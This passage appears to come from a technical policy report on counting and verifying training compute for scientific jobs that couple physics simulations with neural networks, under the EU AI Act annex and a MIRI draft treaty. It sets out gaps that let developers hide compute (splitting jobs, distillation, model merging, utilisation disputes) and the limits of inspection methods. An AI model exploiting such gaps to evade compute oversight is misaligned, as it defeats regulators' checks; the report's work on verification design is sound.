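| Updates plus data generation | Within one job, but rarely across centres | Not if the count follows the data between jobs | Well when the network helps to generate its own data | Heavy |
| Running total | Only with records of saved weights | No, unless the developer breaks the chain of weights | As well as the count it adds up | Record-keeping |

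### Can a computing centre work out the count?

To apply the whole-job rule, the centre needs a measured speed for the physics as well as for the training. The rule looks easiest because the scheduler already records chips and hours, but those records give only an upper limit on the number of operations. For the job with 20 training chips, that limit is 93 times the number the job performed, because the scheduler doesn't record how fast the ocean code ran.

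Counting updates takes less information when the training program has its own chips, as it does here. Hardware records are of little help on shared chips. Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware count includes everything a chip did and cannot be used to trace individual operations to a technique. Current tools also cannot measure GPU utilisation separately for several programs on the same chip. The operator must then rely on the user's program to log its training, or on the network's architecture.

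An "updates only" rule also has to define how to count frozen weights. Scientists often freeze most layers of a trained network and train only the rest on new data. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each use of a frozen weight, because the gradient still has to pass through the frozen layers, and six for each use of a weight that changes. In a network with 10 million weights, of which 1 million change, each use of the whole network therefore takes 4.2 × 10^7 operations, compared with 6 × 10^7 if all the weights changed.

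Drafters who count frozen layers but leave out a differentiable solver need a reason other than the mathematics of the update, because both carry the error back without learning anything. One reason is that frozen layers hold abilities from earlier training, whereas the solver holds only fixed equations.

Data generation is easy to add to the count when it happens inside the same job, but someone else did the computing for a data set like OMol25. Keeping a running total across a chain of jobs requires a record of which weights each job loaded and saved. Schedulers don't keep that record, and the jobs may run at several centres.

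### Splitting, merging and continuing

Under the whole-job rule, the count depends on how the user divides the work into jobs. If the oceanographer saved the ocean output and trained in a separate job, the count for the training job would fall from 1.8 × 10^22 to 6.8 × 10^21, and the simulation job would contain no training to report. Splitting the original job into ten daily jobs would give 1.8 × 10^21 for each. Conversely, the count for a small training task would include all the operations of a large simulation that shared its allocation.

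Moving the simulation elsewhere doesn't change the count of updates, but splitting the training lowers it, to 6.8 × 10^20 a day in this case. The running total solves that problem as long as every job in the chain starts from weights that an earlier job saved.

The simplest way to reset the running total of training compute is to train a new network to imitate the old one's answers instead of reusing its weights, a technique called distillation. The European rules leave out the compute used to train the old network. If a developer replaced an ocean surrogate this way, the total would start again near zero.

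Weights can also branch and recombine. Suppose ten groups take the oceanographer's network after the first 20-chip campaign, and each trains it for another campaign. Each resulting network has a running total of 1.4 × 10^22. If the oceanographer then averages their weights into one network, Erben and colleagues would count the shared first campaign once and add the ten later ones, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22. If the oceanographer instead combines the ten into a mixture of experts, a larger network that sends each input to only a few of its parts, they would take the largest single total, 1.4 × 10^22. They chose this maximum for practicality and acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

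The same recommendation covers models that start from existing weights, which makes the chain of ten campaigns ambiguous. The campaigns add up to 6.8 × 10^22 if they are checkpoints of one run, but their maximum is 6.8 × 10^21 if they are ten models that each started from existing weights. The Commission's annex avoids this ambiguity by including the compute used to produce any weights that a developer merges or starts from.

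For general-purpose models, the Commission also starts the count at the large pre-training run and treats everything the same developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. That works for language models, where one run is much larger than the others. A chain of ten equal ocean campaigns has no obvious large run to start from, so a scientific version of the rule would need to start with the first saved weights.

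The European Commission applies a different rule when another organisation modifies a general-purpose model. That organisation becomes responsible for the model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original figure is unknown and cannot be estimated, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the limit.

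A treaty that used the one-third rule would have a gap. If ten groups in turn each added 30% of a network's original compute, the total would reach four times that amount, and none of them would have become its provider.

### Which count follows capability?

Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that support the scaling laws, but further training after the first large run weakens the link between compute and capability. In one of their examples, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) of the 405-billion-parameter model Tülu used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute for its original training, but raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. In another, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after further training that used about 2% of its original compute.

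No counting rule can capture gains that need so little compute, but a rule can exclude operations that have nothing to do with learning. In the worked job, going from 20 to 200 training chips multiplies the updates by ten, but the whole-job count rises only 4.3 times and its FP16-equivalent only doubles, because the physics accounts for so much of the total. Two networks that differ tenfold in training would therefore look similar in an inspector's files.

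AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is the best argument for counting data generation. By Erben and colleagues' figures, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of this computation.

They therefore propose counting an operation if it either directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their examples of the second kind include self-play and active learning.

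| Simulation | Does its output depend on the network's current state? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The ocean code in the worked job | No | Leave out |
| Most OMol25 calculations | No | Leave out |
| DFT calculations in the molten-salt loop | Yes, the current networks select them | Count |
| Simulations that Breed or OGAS selects | Yes, except for the randomly chosen share | Count the selected ones |
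| A solver inside a differentiable simulator | Yes, because the network's corrections alter each later state | Count |
| A simulator in reinforcement learning | Yes | Count |

The test separates the fixed data sets from the loops and doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, so it is easier to apply than a rule about why a simulation ran. But it is less convincing for physics than for Go. AlphaGo Zero's self-play used the network itself, so a better network produced better games. A DFT code gives the same answer for a molecule regardless of how it was chosen. The network's choice makes the data more useful, but most of the operations would be the same for a random choice.

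Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total. With 200 training chips, the simulation performs 13% of the operations, so an officer could leave it out without deciding whether it counts. With 20 chips it performs 63%, so the officer would have to decide. When the operations are converted to half precision, the simulation's share with 200 chips rises to 38%, so the choice of number format can determine whether anyone has to examine the simulation.

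### How much science each rule would catch

The burden of each rule depends on how long a 2,000-chip job can run before it reaches the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. If the whole job counts, a simulation that updates even one tiny network reaches the threshold after about 8.6 days, or 2.2 days if operations are counted in FP16-equivalents. If only updates count, the job's 20 training chips take 14.6 days to reach it, and a single training chip would take most of a year.

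A rule that counts the whole job would impose the MIRI draft's disclosure and approval steps on any long simulation with a small learning component. Scientists would have good reason to remove the learning or move it into another job, which would slow their work without making anyone safer.

Overcounting also makes enforcement more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement costs rise as a threshold falls, because more organisations become able to break the rule. For the job with 20 training chips, the whole-job count in FP16-equivalents is 7.7 times the count of updates, so using the whole-job count has the same effect on this job as lowering the Monitored Threshold from 10^22 to about 1.3 × 10^21.

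On these tests, the best rule for scientific computing is to sum updates over all jobs that share weights. This keeps the physics in an ordinary coupled job out of the count, and a user gains nothing by splitting the training across jobs. The rule requires records of saved weights, but many groups already keep these to restart their jobs.

When another neural network generates data or feedback that depends on the model in training, the rule should also count the forward passes of both networks. Otherwise it would miss the kind of training that AlphaGo Zero used. This addition leaves out DFT codes and fluid solvers, so it is narrower than the test by Erben and colleagues. Its disadvantage is that it also leaves out ordinary software used as a training environment, though this omission is small for language-model agents.

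### Two meanings of training compute in Europe

The Commission's annex gives "training compute" a narrower meaning (parameter updates) and a wider, cumulative one, so a model can have two correct totals. A developer compares the narrower total with 10^23 FLOP and the wider one with 10^25 FLOP.

Under the narrower meaning, the count for the ocean job covers only the updates. The wider meaning might add the simulation, though the Commission has not addressed physics solvers. With 200 training chips, the narrower count is 6.8 × 10^22 and the wider count is 7.9 × 10^22, a difference of 15%. With 20 training chips, the wider count is 2.7 times the narrower one.

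Two exclusions from the wider count are useful for scientific computing. Developers can leave out purely diagnostic work, such as testing a model, if it doesn't improve the model. By the same logic, coupled climate runs that check whether a frozen network is stable would not count. Developers can also leave out activations (a network's intermediate results) that a program recalculates to save memory.

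Programs that train through a differentiable simulator often recalculate intermediate states for the same reason. If the solver does 77% of the forward work, as on NeuralGCM's coarser grids, and the program recalculates every forward step once, the recalculation would be nearly a third of all operations. But the exclusion covers activations, and the annex does not specify whether a solver's intermediate states count as activations. Subtracting the recalculation also requires the architecture method, since a chip's records do not distinguish repeated operations from new ones.

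The Commission's 30% margin is a share of the figure developers report, whichever estimation method they choose. Developers judge for themselves whether they are within it, and they must document the method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. If the number of chips changes during training, they apply the hardware formula to each period and add the results. That would suit a coupled job that moves chips between simulation and training, provided someone recorded when the chips moved.

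A margin of 30% is tight for scientific jobs. For the 20 training chips, a reported figure of 6.8 × 10^21 is within the margin only if the true value is between 4.8 × 10^21 and 8.9 × 10^21, which corresponds to a utilisation between 28% and 52%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, so an officer who assumed a typical figure could be outside the margin. At 60% utilisation, the job would exceed 10^22.

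Many coupled jobs are much harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues found an average gap of 1.4 times between the hardware and architecture methods across 23 models, but the hardware estimate for the large Melissa run was about 340 times its lowest architecture estimate. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). The annex to their study calls for the harmonic mean instead, which lies closer to the smaller number. The choice of mean hardly matters for language models. For the Melissa run, the geometric mean is about 9.7 × 10^16 FLOP and the harmonic mean about 1.0 × 10^16. Neither is close to the computation the network performed, because both means combine a good estimate with a poor one.

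The margin also makes the threshold imprecise. A developer who reports 8 × 10^22 may have used 1.04 × 10^23 and still be within the rules. A treaty with a ban needs a rule for who bears that uncertainty. One solution is to compare the upper end of the developer's range with the threshold, which would reward careful measurement.

The annex could change, since the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for a review when experience or technology requires one. The guidelines' publication page is dated 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, but this may be a misprint, since the Commission was still offering the 2025 text in August 2026 and there is no other sign of a revision.

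There is more pressure to change the 10^25 threshold than the counting method. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would capture too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite requests from experts and governments.

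### The European filter by kind of model

The choice among the five counting rules affects how large the count is, but for most scientific networks it has less effect than a filter by kind of model, which determines whether the count matters.

The European filter has two steps. The first tests whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. The second is based on what the model can do, and can reverse the first result in either direction. The Commission's example of a weather or physics model trained with 10^24 FLOP fails the first step because it cannot generate any of these outputs. If it can do only its narrow task, the second step confirms that it is out of scope. A model that only transcribes speech passes the first step because it produces text, but is excluded at the second.

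The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the final text introduced this condition on outputs and raised the threshold tenfold. The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by another law firm, Orrick.

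The Commission explained the increase by saying that the models below 10^23 FLOP in its original examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. The MIRI draft may have the same problem, because its Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP falls in the range that the Commission decided to leave to researchers.

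The European filter's main advantage for a computing centre is that it removes almost all false alarms. It would exclude an ocean surrogate, a network for fusion turbulence and NeuralGCM, however the centre counted their operations. Staff can also apply most of the filter before training starts, because the type of data and the form of the output are part of the design.

The meaning of "text" is one difficulty. The Summit team that trained a language-model architecture on chemical compounds wrote each compound as a string of characters, and the Commission counts computer code as text. The second step would probably exclude such a network because it handles only chemistry. But that step requires evidence about a network's abilities, and an inspector often has to decide before the network has any.

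A more serious objection is that a narrow model can be dangerous. A network that designs toxic proteins needs no conversational skills, so it would not meet the European test for general-purpose models, though other laws may apply to it. That test is reasonable for a law about general-purpose products, but a treaty on biological weapons would need a separate list of dangerous subjects.

### The MIRI draft's exemptions

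Scher and colleagues start from the opposite default, defining AI so broadly that a weather model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP would need approval unless the technical body had exempted it. Their restrictions on research are narrower, covering work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification of the agreement.

The drafters defend cautious thresholds on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limits too high could be disastrous. The same reasoning supports a broad definition. If the definition covered only language models, a developer could build another kind of powerful system and claim that the treaty did not apply. Exemptions also leave the decision to an international body. The European approach relies first on the developer's own assessment, which suits a law enforced by fines and courts better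 than an agreement between rivals.

Harmless projects bear the burden until the body acts, and it may act slowly. The drafters place the 10^24 ban only slightly below models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Counted as whole jobs in FP16-equivalents, ten ocean campaigns with 200 training chips reach more than a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's total. The draft would ban them unless the oceanographer obtained an exemption, even though a look at the training data would easily distinguish the two systems.

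Exemptions by field of application are also a poor guide to risk. "Medical technology", one of the draft's examples of a safe activity, could include a network that designs proteins, which has more potential for misuse than one that predicts ocean currents. The drafters list AI-assisted biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI, so the technical body would have to examine exempted medical projects more closely than a climate model with no named exemption.

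### Combining a filter with a count

A treaty can combine the useful parts of each approach by exempting models according to their training data and outputs. The exemption could cover networks that are trained only on measurements or simulations of physical systems and that output only physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure or the forces between atoms. The technical body could exclude named subjects from the exemption, including the design of pathogens and toxins. The centre would still declare the project once and keep its running total, but the project would not need approval for each job.

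The exemption would have to depend on how the weights are used later. Developers increasingly build models that combine several types of data, sometimes by training the parts separately and joining them afterwards. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce every part of such a model. If somebody connected the ocean network to a language model and continued training both, the network would no longer produce only physical quantities, so it would lose the exemption. Its earlier operations, up to 6.8 × 10^23 after ten campaigns with 200 training chips, would then count towards the language model's total. This would be possible only if the centre had kept the count while the exemption applied.

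## Declaring and checking the count

To keep a running total, a computing centre needs the same few facts about every job that changed the network's weights. The operator could enter them on a form before the job starts and correct them when it ends. Checking the form is harder, because researchers designed most available checks for large language models, whose training data are stored on disk and whose chips are used only for training.

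### What the operator would declare

The table shows such a form completed for a hypothetical climate job, the second of the oceanographer's ten-day campaigns on 2,000 H100s. Twenty chips train the surrogate, starting from the weights saved in the first campaign. The ocean code now also contains a small frozen network that estimates mixing between layers of water.

| Entry | Ocean code | Mixing network | Surrogate |
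|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | 300,000, all frozen | 10 million, all trained |
| Chips and hours | 1,980 H100s for 240 hours | Same chips as the ocean code | 20 H100s for 240 hours |
| Number format and speed per chip | 64-bit, 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Included in the ocean code | 16-bit, 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Data source | A saved ocean state | Stored output of a finer simulation | Tiles that the ocean code sends during the job |
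| Parameter updates | None | None | 8.9 million, on 1,280 tiles each |
| Operations in this job | 1.1 × 10^22 | 8.6 × 10^19, included in the ocean code | 6.8 × 10^21 |
| Earlier training | None | 2 × 10^15 FLOP at another centre | 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP in the first campaign |
| Weights kept? | Not applicable | Yes, unchanged | Yes, every hour and at the end |

An officer can check the surrogate's column by calculating the operation count in two ways. A full pass over one 100 by 100 tile takes 6 × 10^11 operations, so 8.9 million updates of 1,280 tiles each take 6.8 × 10^21. Twenty chips running at the declared speed for 864,000 seconds give the same figure. In a real job the two counts would differ somewhat, but a large gap would be a reason to ask questions.

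Whether this job needs approval under the MIRI draft depends on the entry for earlier training. Neither campaign exceeds the Monitored Threshold on its own, but their total of 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP does.

If the training starts as a separate job step, the centre can fill in the chips and hours from its own records. Only the user knows the number of weights and updates. Splitting the form this way makes mistaken or false entries easier to catch, because the centre can check the user's figures against records the user does not control.

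The entry for the data source cannot include the data themselves, although Scher and colleagues would require them in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a more practical option, in which a developer shows where synthetic data came from by providing the program that generated them. For the ocean job, the developer would provide the version of the ocean code, its starting state and its random seeds.

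Operators can declare only limits for jobs that adapt as they run. The draft partly allows for this, because its technical body can approve a set of small changes before the run, and the state then reports each change as it happens. An operator could declare "between 4 and 48 batches per time step", and the officer would count 48 until the final figures arrived.

### Five options for the physics

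In this job, the 1,980 simulation chips are a bigger problem for an inspector than the 20 training chips. The simulation chips could train a far larger network than the surrogate, so somebody has to confirm that they ran an ocean model. Baker and colleagues list five ways to deal with non-AI work on AI chips, but they give each only a line or two and do not discuss jobs that mix physics with training.

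The operator could run the simulation entirely on CPUs, so that every GPU-hour in the job would belong to the training. The large Melissa run and the flat-plate experiment on Polaris already worked this way. This is unrealistic for the ocean job, because matching the 1,980 GPUs would take 3.3 million CPU cores. That figure assumes 4 × 10^9 operations a second per core, the speed used earlier for the OMol25 chemistry calculations.

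Replacing the simulation with a neural network would turn the physics into inference, which an inspector could check like any other inference. In this job, the network must first learn from the ocean code, so the replacement is possible only later in a campaign, if the network becomes accurate and stable enough. The climate networks that crashed within days of simulated time suggest that this can take a while.

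A verification protocol made for the simulation itself is more promising. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a simulation between two randomly chosen saved states or, where a program analyses many separate items, re-running a random sample of them. The second method suits OMol25 very well because its 140 million calculations are separate. They took about 47 core-hours each, so repeating a thousand of them would take less than a thousandth of a percent of the original computing. If 1% of the records were wrong, a thousand random checks would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all of them. Each state in an ocean simulation depends on the one before, so there are no separate items to sample.

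An inspector could also classify the work from the code or from physical signals. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including Fourier transforms, sparse matrix multiplication and an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on, while always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip draws less power because memory speed limits that step.

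How far this carries over to a coupled job is uncertain. The experiment ran each non-AI program alone in a loop, so it did not include a chip that alternates between physics and training. Its language models had 4 to 21 billion weights, 400 to 2,100 times as many as the ocean surrogate. The surrogate's updates would be much shorter and perhaps invisible. When the two programs use different chips, though, an inspector could classify each chip separately instead of giving the mixed job one label.

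False alarms are another difficulty at this scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) fitted a model only to permitted work and treated any departure from it as suspicious. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in the ocean job produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 55,000 in ten days. A single alarm is too little evidence to establish the rate, and the experiment covered only idle chips, training and inference. Before the method could be used on the ocean job, the model would have to be fitted to ocean code as permitted work.

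Baker and colleagues also mention patterns of data movement, which may suit simulations better. Chips that run an ocean model exchange data mainly with their neighbours at every time step, whereas training chips average their gradients across the whole group. Some ocean codes also sum values over all the chips, for example to compute surface pressure, so the two patterns can overlap.

An inspector can classify computation from the code if the program keeps its parts separate. For training code, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring one function for the forward pass and the error, one for the backward pass and one for the update. An inspector could then quickly find the learning in most coupled jobs. In a differentiable simulator, however, the solver would sit inside the forward-pass function, so the requirement would not separate the simulation from the learning.

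The last option is to let inspectors see everything, which Baker and colleagues suggest for work that is not sensitive. It suits the ocean job best. Many oceanographers publish their code and results anyway, and an inspector with an account on the machine could read the programs and follow the logs. The centre would still have to confirm that the code the inspector read is the code that ran. Weapons laboratories and many companies could not allow open access. The MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites and relies more on automated checks there.

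Under the draft, if the technical body decides that the available methods cannot rule out prohibited activity on some AI chips, the operator has to switch those chips off. A centre therefore has a strong interest in having at least one method that works for its physics codes.

### Re-running part of the training

The most direct check on the 20 training chips is partial re-execution. The operator saves checkpoints of the network's weights at intervals. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them on a machine that both sides trust, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. A close match is good evidence that the declared updates produced the declared weights. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three of the eight proposals they compared include this kind of re-execution. Re-execution works best when the training data are a fixed set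 of files and a random seed determines their order.

In-situ training lacks both. The tiles stay in the buffer for only a few uses, so the inspector has no data to train on. A seed also doesn't fix the order, because it determines only which place in the buffer the program draws from. The tile in that place depends on when each tile arrived, and therefore on network traffic and how fast each simulation chip ran. Two runs with the same seed can train on the same tiles in a different order and end with different weights.

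Repeating the simulation to recreate the tiles brings in the third problem, rounding. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they become available because this is faster.

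A turbulent simulation magnifies such differences. Suppose the gap between two runs of the ocean model doubles every simulated day. With 64-bit numbers, the gap starts at about one part in 10^16 and is as large as the currents after 53 doublings. The job simulates about 12 days per hour of computing, so a repeat from the starting state would show different eddies little more than four hours into a ten-day run. The repeat could be equally good oceanography, but it would not contain the tiles on which the network trained.

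Frequent checkpoints of the ocean would largely solve this. Over one hour, the same doubling rate increases the gap to only about 6 parts in 10^13. Frequent checkpoints would help less in simulations of fast, small-scale turbulence, because the gap can double many more times in an hour of computing.

For language model inference, Baker and colleagues recommend whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition does not change the result. This does not help an ocean code that needs 64-bit precision. Some climate codes can already repeat a run exactly on the same machine, which their developers use to test changes, but exact repetition is rarely guaranteed on different hardware.

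An inspector repeating a training run can accept small differences in the result. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments the effect of hardware randomness was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. They would also like the order of the training data to be verifiably random, which makes a false record harder to construct, but they note that this is impossible when the model being trained generates its own data, as in active learning. Streamed data pose a milder version of this problem, because the buffer shuffles only the data it holds.

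### What the operator would have to save

The missing records can be saved, and for this job they are small enough to manage. Each tile covers 10,000 points and stores eight 32-bit numbers at each one: the temperature, the salinity and two components of the current, both now and an hour later. That comes to 320 kilobytes per tile. If the network uses each tile ten times, the ocean code sends about 1.1 billion tiles. The buffer holds a million tiles. The ocean state takes up 8 gigabytes on each of the 1,980 simulation chips.

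| What the operator saves | Size for the whole job |
|---|---|
| Program versions, settings and random seeds | A few megabytes |
| The surrogate's weights and optimizer records, every hour | 29 GB |
| A list of the tiles in every batch | 91 GB |
| Tiles for 22 randomly chosen hours, with the buffer's contents | 40 TB |
| Every tile that the ocean code sent | 365 TB |
| The full state of the ocean, every hour | 3.8 PB |

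The items in the first three rows are small enough to require of every job. Saving all the tiles would take about 180 two-terabyte drives. At the prices Baker and colleagues use in their estimates ($90 a drive and $2 an hour for an H100), the drives would cost about $16,000 and the computing $960,000.

One estimate puts the cost of storing users' data for language models at about 0.01% of the cost of computing at most. The ocean job needs far more storage relative to its computing because a surrogate learns from bulky data with little arithmetic. The ocean network needs about 60,000 times as many bytes of training data per operation as a language model with 405 billion parameters.

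Checking a random sample of hours would be enough for most purposes. At the end of each hour, the operator could give the inspector a hash, a short code calculated from that hour's files. Altering the files would change the code. The inspector would then decide at random whether the operator must keep the files. This choice has to come after the hash because, as Baker and colleagues warn, an operator who knows in advance which data will be sampled could adjust the work to suit. If a tenth of the hours were wrongly declared, a random sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Re-running the 22 hours would take 440 chip-hours, compared with 4,800 for the training itself.

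Saving the tiles is better than saving the ocean's state. The state takes ten times the storage, and an inspector would need 1,980 chips for an hour to recreate one hour of tiles from it, 99 times as many as the training check needs. An inspector who only wants to know what kind of data the network saw can look at a few saved tiles and see maps of temperature and currents.

Storage is a serious obstacle to re-execution for the largest streams. The 256 plasma simulations in the Recycler job would send 138 terabytes each, or 35 petabytes in total. A job like that can practically be re-executed only from a stored random sample of its stream.

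### Accounting for every chip-hour

A successful re-run shows that the 20 chips did the declared training, but it provides no evidence about the other 1,980. Verification researchers propose compute accounting for those. As Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator would argue that the centre keeps a register of what its chips did, that inspectors verify as much of the register as they can, and that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

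The size of the remainder depends on the chips' capacity, which is far more than the job used. Suppose inspectors verify 95% of the ocean job's capacity of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The remaining 5% is 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than eight times the Monitored Threshold and twelve times the declared training. To bring the remainder below the threshold of 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have to verify 99.4% of capacity.

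Accounting works much better for enforcing the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, because any remainder below 58% would rule out a prohibited run in this job. Over a full year, however, 5% of the capacity of 2,000 chips adds up to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could not assume that a small remainder from any one job was harmless.

Physics makes 95% hard to reach. The whole job performs 1.8 × 10^22 operations, about 1% of capacity, so a comparison of operations alone would leave 99% unexplained. Baker and colleagues convert the declared operations into the chip-hours that they should have taken:

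chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

For the ocean code, at a tenth of the H100's 64-bit peak, this gives the full 475,000 chip-hours. If the inspector thinks a good ocean code should reach 12%, it gives 396,000. A disagreement over two percentage points of utilisation therefore leaves 79,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough for 2.8 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 28 times the Monitored Threshold.

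Baker and colleagues would estimate the best achievable utilisation for AI work from similar jobs and from theory. Ocean codes differ too much for that, but an inspector could time the declared code in a short test on the same chips. Some variation would remain, like the unexplained 12% gap between two Recycler runs of the same size.

Power meters can show that a chip was busy, and Baker and colleagues also consider estimating its operations from the electricity it used. But the energy per operation depends on the number format and on how much data the chip moves to and from memory, so a conversion rate from language models would be wrong for an ocean code. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also casts doubt on meters, concluding that without on-site sensors, re-running the declared work adds almost nothing once inspectors have checked its number format.

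Restricting the number format may be the best way to shrink the unverified remainder. The MIRI draft lets the technical body limit the precision at which chips operate, to separate AI from other work. If the 1,980 simulation chips could do only 64-bit arithmetic, the job's capacity would fall from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An unverified 5% would then be 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the Monitored Threshold, but it would be 2.4 × 10^22, above the threshold, if each 64-bit operation counts as four. The restriction would need a lock that the operator could not undo. It would also keep those chips from running frozen networks in 16 bits, and from running the many physics codes that now do part of their arithmetic in 32.

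### Limits on the links between chips

Five of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten limit bandwidth, the rate at which chips can exchange data. In an example for language models, Scher and Thiergart divide a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod (400 gigabits a second) and very slow ones between pods (1 megabit a second).

Limiting the bandwidth between pods could slow training without slowing inference, because gradients are much larger than text. In ordinary training of a language model with 405 billion parameters, each pod would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients a second. For inference, a pod is estimated to need only about 85 kilobytes of text a second. Newer training methods might reduce the gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13 megabytes a second, but a limit of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second would still make training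 across pods about a hundred times slower. Loading the model through such a link would take about 75 days, so the proposal would allow a fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Simulations need fast links all the time, so an occasional fast connection would not help. Each chip holds a block of the ocean, and at every time step it needs the latest values from the edges of its neighbours' blocks. Suppose a block has 1,000 by 1,000 columns and 100 levels, with ten 64-bit numbers in each cell, and the code needs a border two cells wide. The data for one edge is then 16 megabytes. A pod of 8 by 16 blocks has 48 outer edges, so it has to send 768 megabytes to other pods at every step. At five steps a second, that takes 31 gigabits a second, about 31,000 times the limit of 1 megabit a second. At the limit, a single step would take 1.7 hours and the ten-day job more than 800 years.

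Scher and Thiergart acknowledge similar trouble with images and video, where the output is much larger than text. Ensembles of small simulations would fare slightly better than the ocean model. Each Recycler simulation ran on four nodes, or 32 chips, and would fit inside a pod, but the 138 terabytes of training data would take 35 years to get out at that speed.

Limiting only outgoing data could still be useful for the 20 training chips. They receive about 3.4 gigabits of tiles a second but only need to send out a 120-megabyte checkpoint every hour, which fits within 1 megabit a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest that incoming and outgoing limits could differ. An outgoing limit would show that the 20 chips were not sending gradients to a larger training run, but the 1,980 simulation chips would keep their fast connections and need some other check.

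### Jobs below the scale of the tools

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computing that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and say that it may be practical to set the threshold far higher. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 50% of peak perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half of the European threshold for systemic risk, so their methods are on roughly the right scale for the AI Act. That total is also five times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, so the draft's entire supervised range, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, lies below the scale for which they designed the checks.

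The limit is deliberate. Covering smaller jobs would require inspectors to intrude on ordinary computing, and methods that rely on random samples and approximate measurements may not be able to tell a small violation from noise. The ocean job shows the second problem, since the remainder from accounting is twelve times the training that the inspectors want to count. Campaigns are even harder to check, because thirty small jobs at three centres may train one network for months without ever occupying thousands of chips.

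Whistleblowers and interviews, which Baker and colleagues partly rely on, are also weaker safeguards at this scale. A large AI project has hundreds of employees who might notice a false declaration, while a surrogate may be built by three or four scientists. On a shared research machine, however, the staff who run the scheduler usually work for the centre, not the project. They have no stake in the result, and they hold the record of which programs ran on which chips. Centres often delete these records eventually, so a treaty that relies on them would have to specify how long to keep them.
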